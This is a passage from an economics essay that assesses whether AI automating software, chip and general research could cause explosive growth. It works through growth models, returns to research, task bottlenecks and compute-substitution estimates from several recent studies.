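Jones and Summers then consider why this might be too high. If the benefits take 6.5 years to arrive, which they consider a middling estimate, the return falls to $9.60 per dollar, and a 20-year delay cuts it to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only when firms build them into new equipment, the cost must include that equipment, which lowers the return to between $4.00 and $5.30 before accounting for delay. They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure, and think that better measurement of prices or health could raise it to $10 or $20.

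The calculation behind the 13.3 figure assumes that all growth came from research, so it cannot show how much actually did. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy finds the thought experiment compelling but wants the result checked against data, and names a paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens as one of two recent papers that make progress on this.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that research produced just 20% of growth, each dollar spent on it still returned $2.70 (a fifth of $13.30), or $1.90 after a delay of 6.5 years. Research can be an excellent investment even if it produces a small share of growth, because it costs so little.

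The same reasoning undermines Erdil and Barnett's comparison of 1% more labour with 1% more research. If labour as a whole costs 20 times as much as research labour, enough AI to add 5% to the workforce would double the number of researchers. Using that AI in production would raise output by about 3%. Using it in research would eventually raise TFP by 25% with the elasticity of 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues, or by 9% with the much lower one that Erdil and Barnett prefer. These estimates leave out the extra laboratories and equipment the new researchers would need, and the gains could take decades. Still, the first AI workers might well do more good in research than anywhere else.

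Returns to research diminish faster than returns to labour, so research's advantage would not last. With the lower elasticity, production becomes the better use of AI labour once that labour is about three-quarters the size of today's workforce, compared with about 30 times its size with an elasticity of 0.32. Erdil and Barnett also make a good commercial argument that the owners of AI systems may earn more by selling ordinary labour, even when research would do society more good, because most of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it.

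### From a historical share to a thousandfold increase

An input's contribution to growth depends on how strongly output responds to it and how fast it grows. In the 1990s, the US stock of computers and other information-processing equipment grew by 13.6% a year and added 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Between 2007 and 2019, it grew by 6.9% a year and added 0.2 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the later period would have underestimated how much computers could add to productivity growth when their stock grew faster.

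Research has grown slowly for as long as the Bureau has tracked it. In the Bureau's 2018 tables, the combined stock of private and public research rises by about 3.7% a year between 1987 and 2016. If that growth produced Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points, then 1% more research raises TFP by roughly 0.11%. This is only a third of the figure from Bloom and colleagues, but a small exponent can still matter when research grows a thousandfold:

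$$1000^{0.11} \approx 2.1 \qquad\qquad 1000^{0.32} \approx 9.1$$

With the extra capital that follows, output per person would be about 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been with the lower exponent, and about 40 times with the higher one. If the whole gain arrived over 20 years, annual growth would rise by six or seven percentage points in the lower case and about 20 in the higher. The lower result fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction of at least a few points. The higher result is transformative growth, but only until the one-off gain runs out.

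Neither exponent is reliable for a thousandfold increase in research, since both come from decades in which research grew by a few per cent a year. Jones and Summers give a reason to expect good returns from additional research. Investors and funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, so the projects they now turn down may not be much worse than the ones they accept. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. This is a decent argument for doubling research budgets, but a thousandfold increase would go far beyond the projects that funders now reject, and firms would have to put the results to use much faster than they ever have.

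## When does automated research make growth explode?

A thousandfold rise in research would greatly increase output, but growth would then return to its old rate. For growth to keep accelerating, higher output would have to lead to more researchers, who would then raise output further. This doesn't happen with human researchers, since people have generally had fewer children as they got richer, but a richer economy can buy more computers to run AI researchers.

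Davidson and colleagues model research as a network of fields, in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software and chips, which has the same effect as adding artificial researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers. Growth becomes explosive in the formal sense if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

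### Adding up the loops

The size of the artificial research workforce depends on how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many dollars go on computers. Call the growth rates of the first two $g_S$ (software) and $g_H$ (chips). If society spends a constant fraction of its output on computers, that spending grows at the same rate as output, $g_Y$. The artificial workforce then grows at

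$$x = g_S + g_H + g_Y$$

Now suppose AI does a share $f$ of the research in some field, and a fixed number of people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, research input in that field grows at $f \times x$, and technology there grows at $r$ times that rate, where $r$ is the returns to research.

The returns differ a lot between fields. For software, $r$ is about 1, though the evidence for that is shaky. For chips it is about 5, the inverse of the $\beta$ of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply. For all other research, which I will call *general research* from here on, it is 0.32. Dividing by the labour share of 0.6, to include the capital that follows better technology, turns this into 0.53. Finally, if AI also did a share $f_Y$ of the work in production, that would add $f_Y \times x$ to the growth of output. So

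$$g_S = 1 f_S\,x \qquad g_H = 5 f_H\,x \qquad g_Y = (0.53 f_A + f_Y)\,x$$

where $f_A$ is the automated share of general research. Adding the three together gives

$$x = (1 f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y)\,x$$

The bracket measures how strongly the workforce feeds back on itself. If it equals 0.5, then 1% more artificial researchers eventually lead to another 0.5%, which lead to another 0.25%, and the process fades. If it equals 2, each round is twice the size of the one before. Growth is therefore explosive when

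$$1 f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1$$

This version assumes that people and AI can replace each other fairly easily within each field. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds even with bottlenecks, as long as task automation advances fast enough.

### Which research may the AI do?

If people do all the production, $f_Y$ is zero and everything depends on the three research terms.

| Research that AI does in full | Sum | Result |
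|---|---|---|
| General research only | 0.53 | Not explosive |
| Software research only | 1 | On the boundary |
| Software and general research | 1.53 | Explosive |
| Chip research only | 5 | Explosive |
| All research | 6.53 | Explosive |

On these numbers, AI cannot make growth explode by automating research in chemistry, medicine and engineering but not in software or chips. If it automates all research, the result is more than six times the threshold, even with people still doing every job in production.

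The exclusion of chip research would also have to be quite strict, because with general research fully automated, automating about 9% of chip research would close the remaining gap of 0.47. That estimate uses a coefficient of 5, which is probably generous because it measures chips by density rather than value. If the right figure is 2.5, the gap closes at about 19%. Unlike better software, a better chip design also adds no computing until people have built a factory to make it.

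Automating general research alone makes growth explode if $r$ divided by the labour share exceeds one, which requires an $r$ above 0.6. The usual estimate of 0.32 is well below that, and so is the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues found. But Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling average ability of researchers implies an $r$ of about one, which raises the ratio to 1.67. If they are right, growth in the model would explode even if AI were not used in software, chips or production at all, just because richer economies buy more computers. This disagreement seems to me more important than the one over whether AI should be allowed to improve itself, because the value of $r$ determines whether excluding self-improvement makes any difference.

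### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their model, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. They calibrated the model to recent trends in AI progress and describe it as simple.

If the 5% covers chip research, general research and production alike, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33. The simulation is therefore not quite a research-only case, but removing the 5% of production only lowers the sum to 1.28. Removing the 5% of chip research as well lowers it to 1.03. On these numbers, the small amount of automation in chip research does the most to push the model past the boundary.

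The model's date for the singularity is much less robust than the direction of the effect. The total of 1.33 is fairly far above the threshold, but three-quarters of it comes from the software term, so a modest cut in the returns to software research would delay the singularity or prevent it.

### Fast growth without an explosion

If the sum is below one, growth cannot accelerate forever, but it can still be very fast, because software and chips can improve without help from AI and every improvement adds to the artificial workforce.

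Suppose that AI does all general research and nothing else, while the human workforce grows at a rate $n$. Output then grows at

$$g_Y = 0.533\,(g_S + g_H + g_Y) + n$$

and solving for $g_Y$ gives

$$g_Y = \frac{0.533\,(g_S + g_H) + n}{0.467}$$

With $n$ at 1% a year, three assumptions about AI progress give very different results. The calculations come directly from the model and assume no bottlenecks.

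If AI never improves after it takes over research, output grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.5% in the same model without any automation. The economic loop alone therefore adds only about 0.6 percentage points.

If human researchers keep improving software and chips, and their number grows with the population at 1% a year, software improves by 1% a year and chips by 5%. Each rate is the 1% growth in researchers multiplied by the return to research, which is 1 for software and 5 for chips. Output then grows by about 9% a year and doubles in under eight years.

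If software and chips improve at roughly their recent rates of 110% and 37% a year, output grows by about 170% a year. These rates compound continuously, so at 110% software efficiency triples each year, and at 170% the economy grows more than fivefold.

That last figure is not a realistic forecast. An economy would have to build five times as many power stations, roads and houses in a year, or find a way to do without them. The assumption behind the figure also could not hold for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. Ten years of tripling would multiply them by 59,000.

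The results also depend on the returns to general research:

| Returns to general research | AI never improves | Software 1%, chips 5% | Software 110%, chips 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 107% |
| 0.32 | 2.1% | 9.0% | 170% |
| 1 | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive |

The top row uses the low figure implied by Erdil and Barnett's growth accounting. At that figure, automating general research hardly matters unless AI itself is improving extremely fast.

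Steady growth of 30% a year needs less than the last column might suggest. Software and chips together would have to improve by about 21% a year with returns of 0.32, 34% with returns of 0.25, and 111% with returns of 0.11. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, chips alone would provide an improvement of 35% a year. The chip industry kept up that pace for four decades by increasing its number of human researchers by nearly 7% a year. So with returns of 0.25 or more and no bottlenecks, general research could bring transformative growth for decades without AI working on itself.

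*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes an argument of this kind, starting from existing trends in AI and not from a feedback loop. It reports that the computing power used for training is growing, while the amount needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. Together, these trends raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. Better use of models after training may add another factor of three, though this is an informal estimate from Anthropic.

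A century of TFP growth at 1.2% a year multiplies technology by about 3.3. To achieve that in a decade, according to the equation for technology with returns of 0.32, research effort would have to grow about 1.9-fold every year if researchers never duplicated each other's work, and about 2.7-fold with heavy duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$). Both figures are far below tenfold. If research effort grew fivefold a year, TFP after a decade would be about 53 times its starting level with no duplication, or 16 times with heavy duplication.

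The comparison with training compute is loose, because ten times the effective training compute gives a better model rather than ten times as many researchers, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. But the claim about technology holds even if research effort grows at a small fraction of the rate of training compute, as long as something like the historical returns to research continues to apply to increases this large.

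### Is the software loop strong enough yet?

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Economists are less certain, because each improvement may be harder to make than the last, even for a machine that can improve itself.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems speed up AI progress even when the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power stay fixed. They multiply three quantities:

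$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

They put the returns to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Across past models, each 1% increase in effective computing has come with a gain of about 0.065 points. The product therefore exceeds one if each additional point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive.

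The best available figure for the actual effect is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

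Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. People are also bad at judging how much a tool has helped them, and an engineer who writes code faster may spend longer waiting for experiments.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, while each of the last four points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think that the effect is rising. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share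 of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. (That shows how much OpenAI wants the help, which is not quite the same as how much the help achieves.)

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research input, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

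This doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues, who work out what happens once AI has taken over software research, whereas the 9% applies to AI that mostly assists people. Cunningham and colleagues also leave the economic loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower. Their figures can be read as an estimate of the software term's current size. At 9% per point, 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by nearly 0.6%, so the term is at most about 0.6 today, and about 0.3 if the true productivity gain is twofold.

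### When better software does not mean better chemistry

In their condition, Davidson and colleagues assume that better software raises the output of artificial researchers in every field, which may be wrong. Optimising an algorithm suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result immediately. An AI that becomes excellent at it may remain mediocre at planning a clinical trial.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy.

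In the growth model, suppose AI does all software and general research, but gains in software are useless outside software. The sum of 1.53 no longer applies. Software accelerates, because its own loop is at the boundary and a growing economy keeps adding computers. General research benefits only from the extra computers, so output grows at 2.1% a year, the same as with AI that never improves. This assumption is extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI optimising for narrow benchmarks might happen to find a method that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

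Acceleration can also stop within software research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use a thousandfold saves almost half the total, and further improvements to it save almost nothing more. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

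### More researchers or better ones?

A simple model of research adds up each worker's contribution, so enough mediocre researchers can replace one excellent one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would have done the job better.

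His own model divides AI research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Both have to improve quickly for the software loop to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing for its tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks, so the artificial workforce doesn't grow.

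Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and the smaller of the two returns has to exceed one for growth to explode. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares the falling cost of getting a given score on fixed tests with the growth of staff at AI companies. He estimates returns of 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI a little more than twice as efficient.

Measuring capability is harder, because there is no complete list of the tasks in AI research. He uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, he gets returns of 3.45.

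Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, which is surprising because much of the public argument is about what AI can and cannot do. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws, and both returns exceed one in 49%. He warns against reading the second figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is old or indirect.

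Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency counts only staff as research input, and staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing used for experiments, and use a threefold annual rise in research input. With that figure, Tadepalli's estimate would fall to 0.84, and the software loop would fade. Other published estimates also fall on both sides of one. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from computer chess, while later studies got about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.9 from language models. The coefficient of 1 in Davidson and colleagues' condition is a reasonable summary of these estimates, but they don't show which side of the boundary software research is on.

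Returns could be even lower if copies of one AI system repeat each other's work more often than people do. Because $r$ falls in proportion to $\lambda$, a 10% drop in $\lambda$ would be enough to lower $r$ from 1.07 to 0.96.

How far the returns exceed one matters almost as much as whether they do. Suppose that AI does all software research on a fixed stock of computers, starting from Tadepalli's estimate that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms. Without duplication, the time until the equations reach infinity is

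$$t^* = \frac{r}{(r-1) \times 0.92}$$

This comes to a little over two years if $r$ is 1.9, about five years if it is 1.26, and nearly 17 years if it is 1.07. If $r$ is just above the boundary, an "explosion" would look like the earlier steady progress for most of a decade.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these calculations treat feedback as continuous, as though every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, AI companies design a model, train it, test it and only then use it to build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

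If a quantity starts at 1 and its growth per year equals its own square, it reaches infinity after exactly one year when the feedback is continuous. If the feedback arrives in yearly steps, the quantity goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the quantity remains finite in every year.

A true singularity requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how that could happen. Suppose artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Each cycle only has to double the speed, because each takes half as long as the one before.

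If no cycle can take less than a month, because factories and training runs need at least that long, the acceleration stops after the fifth doubling. Speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks cycle times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default outcome of strong feedback.

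For economic growth, the minimum length of a cycle matters more than the fact that output never becomes infinite. A software company might train a new model in weeks, but the economic cycle is longer because people have to put a discovery into production before anyone can spend the proceeds on computers. If each cycle took two years, output would have to rise by about 70% per cycle to average 30% growth a year.

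## What slows research once AI does the thinking?

The condition for explosive growth is based on the assumption that people and AI can replace each other fairly easily within each field. A drug laboratory with a million AI theorists and ten technicians would choose its experiments very well, but it could run only as many as the ten technicians can manage. Research could go twice as fast or hundreds of times as fast, depending on how much the technicians slow down the theorists.

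### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks. For a cancer drug, the tasks include identifying a mutation, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts the protein, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. AI's effect then depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

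Let $Z$ be the thing that researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells. In the notation used so far, Jones's equation is

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \zeta Z^{\phi} R, \qquad R = \left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,dj\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The first half is the familiar idea production function without duplication ($\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 1-\beta$). In the second half, which is new, tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, $r(j)$ is the amount of work that goes into task $j$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

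$R$ is a kind of average, and $\sigma$ determines which kind. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at 1, and one improves a thousandfold. With perfect substitution, $R$ is the ordinary average and rises to about 500. At $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ is the harmonic mean and rises only to just under 2. If the tasks cannot substitute for each other ($\sigma = 0$), $R$ equals the smaller number and stays at 1.

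A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task whenever the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Suppose machines become $k$ times as productive, and people keep only a share $h$ of the tasks they now do. The laboratory's research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\left[k^{-(1-\sigma)}\,\frac{1-h(1-q)}{q}\,s + h(1-s)\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

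where $s$ is the share of research spending that goes on machines at the start and $q$ is the share of tasks that machines already do. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones mostly sets $s$ to one third. He sets $q$ to one half as an illustration and $\sigma$ to 0.5. These are some of his results:

| What changes | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
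| The same, but only for the half of those tasks that AI can do | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every task, but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The figure in the third row is surprisingly low for complete automation. With these numbers, machines start out about four times as cost-effective as people, which limits the gain from replacing everybody with more of the same machines. An AI that cost as much as the researcher it replaced would not increase the research done per dollar. To speed research up tenfold, AI has to take over more than half of what people now do. Machines also have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of that work, or about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

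Jones thinks that much smaller gains would still matter. If growth were 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years. That is the same 1.44-fold speed-up as in the second row of the table. But a single improvement of that size would not keep growth at 2.6%. With returns to research of 0.32, output would end up about 21% higher and growth would fall back.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

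Jones takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei used it for a question he thought people should ask about any task: how much does being smarter help, how soon, and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful?

Jones calculates the marginal return to machine intelligence, which is the percentage by which research speeds up when machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they do. In his model, this return equals $s$, the machines' share of research spending, so it starts at about 0.33. It falls as machines improve, because laboratories spend more of their money on the people who have become the bottleneck. Once machines are 100 times as productive, the formula gives a return of only about 0.05.

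Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology. Jones replies that if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, those geniuses cannot deliver a tenfold acceleration, however many there are. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Amodei's virtual biologist can also direct robots and human assistants. The acceleration therefore depends on how many of the tasks that currently need a person could be done by robots.

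What slows research will differ between fields. Jones expects enormous gains from superintelligence in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins, which had been very hard for people, but Jones argues that knowing a protein's shape does not by itself speed up drug design very much. He makes a similar point about GNoME, another DeepMind tool, in a talk for the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026). GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were already known, but somebody still has to find out which of them are useful.

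In the talk, he is more hopeful about creativity. Each researcher knows a shrinking share of science, and researchers' work tends to have less impact when they move away from their own speciality. A model trained on all of science could combine ideas that no single person knows. The equation represents this only crudely, as higher productivity at existing tasks, so it may underestimate the effect of an AI that finds a completely different route to the same result.

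### A ceiling on research

Jones considers one laboratory that can hire as many people as it can afford. Holding the number of researchers fixed makes more sense for the whole economy and leads to a simpler formula.

Suppose that $L$ researchers divide their time equally among all tasks, so that $R = L$. AI then takes over a share $f$ of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of work on them. When $\sigma$ is below one, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so unlimited work adds zero to the integral and only the human tasks still count. If the researchers all move to those tasks, each task gets $L/(1-f)$, and

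$$R = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L\,(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Research can therefore rise by a factor of at most $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 times with no substitution between tasks and 100 times with $\sigma = 0.5$. The first factor of ten comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task. With $\sigma = 0.5$, substitution adds another factor of ten, because unlimited work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

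The next table also gives the effect on output per person, using the same returns to research (0.32) and labour share (0.6) as before. These are long-run levels relative to the old path, and the economy would take decades to reach them.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Research, $\sigma = 0$ | Output, $\sigma = 0$ | Research, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times | 2.1 times |
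| 90% | 10 times | 3.4 times | 100 times | 12 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 12 times | 10,000 times | 136 times |

The formula assumes that a theorist can become a good technician, which is optimistic. If nobody can change jobs, each human task gets only as much work as before, and the ceiling falls to $(1-f)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With AI doing 90% of the tasks, research then speeds up tenfold at $\sigma = 0.5$ and not at all at $\sigma = 0$. So a large part of the benefit depends on people retraining. Computer scientists call the tenfold case Amdahl's law. If a programmer eliminates 90% of a program's running time, the program still takes a tenth as long as before.

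The best evidence for $\sigma$ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they inferred $\sigma$ from differences between the people on a team, and the elasticity between people and machines might differ.

History also suggests that $\sigma$ is below one. Jones says inverting a matrix that takes his computer a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Erdil and Barnett make the same argument about software libraries and laboratory equipment, which have automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it.

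This evidence is a weaker guide to the future than it might seem. If those tools took over 10% of researchers' work, the formula allows a gain of only 11% at $\sigma = 0$ and 23% at $\sigma = 0.5$, so we shouldn't have expected a dramatic acceleration. But it gives gains of tenfold or more once AI does 90% of the work.

### What if people's share keeps shrinking?

The ceiling changes if $f$ changes. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough, but not if some tasks are never automated.

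The ceiling formula can be used to estimate roughly how quickly automation must proceed. If the human share of tasks halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year at $\sigma = 0$ (no substitution) and quadruples at $\sigma = 0.5$. Steady output growth of 30% a year requires research input to grow by about 64% a year. For the ceiling to rise that fast, the human share has to fall by 39% a year at $\sigma = 0$, or by 22% a year at $\sigma = 0.5$. After a decade, people would be doing about one 140th of their original tasks in the first case and one twelfth in the second. The artificial workforce would also have to grow fast enough to do all the other tasks. Growth that is explosive in the formal sense requires the human share to fall at an increasing rate, because a steady percentage fall raises the ceiling only at a steady rate.

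If people always keep some of the tasks, growth cannot explode in the formal sense, but the economy could still grow a lot. If they always kept 1%, output per person could reach 12 to 136 times its level on the old path. Spread over 30 years, that would add roughly 9 to 18 percentage points to annual growth.

The human share of research tasks might not keep falling. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the others. New instruments also create new tasks for people. Anyone who expects AI to remove the last few per cent needs a reason to think it will remove human tasks faster than it creates them.

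### Which tasks would people keep?

The formula requires an estimate of $f$. In Erdil and Barnett's exercise with medical scientists, six of 14 tasks needed only abstract reasoning, which gives an $f$ of 43%. Weighting the tasks by their official importance scores lowers this slightly, to 40%. At 43%, research can rise to at most 1.75 times its current level with no substitution, and to about three times at $\sigma = 0.5$.

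Three of the six tasks they gave to AI are hardly research: teaching medical procedures, conferring with health departments about safety standards, and advising physicians. They also ruled out four largely mental tasks, such as planning studies and investigating the causes of diseases. If AI took over those four too, $f$ would rise to 71% and the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be about 12 times. The answer can therefore depend heavily on one person's view of whether "plan and direct studies" needs a body.

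They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things or managing long projects. Managing long projects is a much weaker obstacle here. An AI that could reason only in short bursts would fail at it, but it is still thinking, so the AI in the thinking-only version of the thought experiment could do it.

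The underlying survey, O\*NET, is also too coarse for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) notes that the first task on its list for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. The same article proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). These ratings are subjective too, but a task like watching a training run for faults is specific enough to test. Some human tasks might also disappear. For example, artificial researchers may not need to write each other memos.

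A list of tasks also leaves out the time that experiments take. More laboratories can study more questions at once, but they can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. Better thinking shortens the series only if it makes some of the experiments unnecessary.

### Does AI research need more computers or more thought?

AI research needs computing power for experiments, though it doesn't need a wet laboratory. Once all the available computing power is in use, the feedback loop in software slows down unless researchers can substitute more thinking for some of the computing.

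*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

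In the baseline version, the input is the total amount of computing used for research. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, such experiments became more expensive even as each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

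The condition for a software explosion depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If it is above one, an explosion with computing hardware held fixed requires returns to research above one, which is roughly what the evidence suggests. If it is below one, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

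| Data | Elasticity, total computing | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (27 observations) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices (27) | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, so even the baseline does not reliably support the optimistic view.

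The experiments version has a worse problem. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what they use for training, a figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so this assumption makes it the same for every company in every year. Without variation, the data provide little evidence of how companies would trade experiments for something else. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

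The evidence is therefore too weak to choose between the two versions. A middling elasticity would allow some acceleration before a shortage of computing limited it. At 0.7, the figure that Erdil and Barnett quote for labour and capital in manufacturing, unlimited thinking on fixed computers could raise research effort to about 8.5 times its starting level, if computing starts with a 40% share of costs. AI might also become better at learning from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a frontier model is as informative as a full-sized one, the same computers can run a thousand times as many. But a one-off gain of this sort would only postpone the shortage, and avoiding it would require AI to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments.

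### More code than progress

AI companies quickly automated coding, a large part of their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

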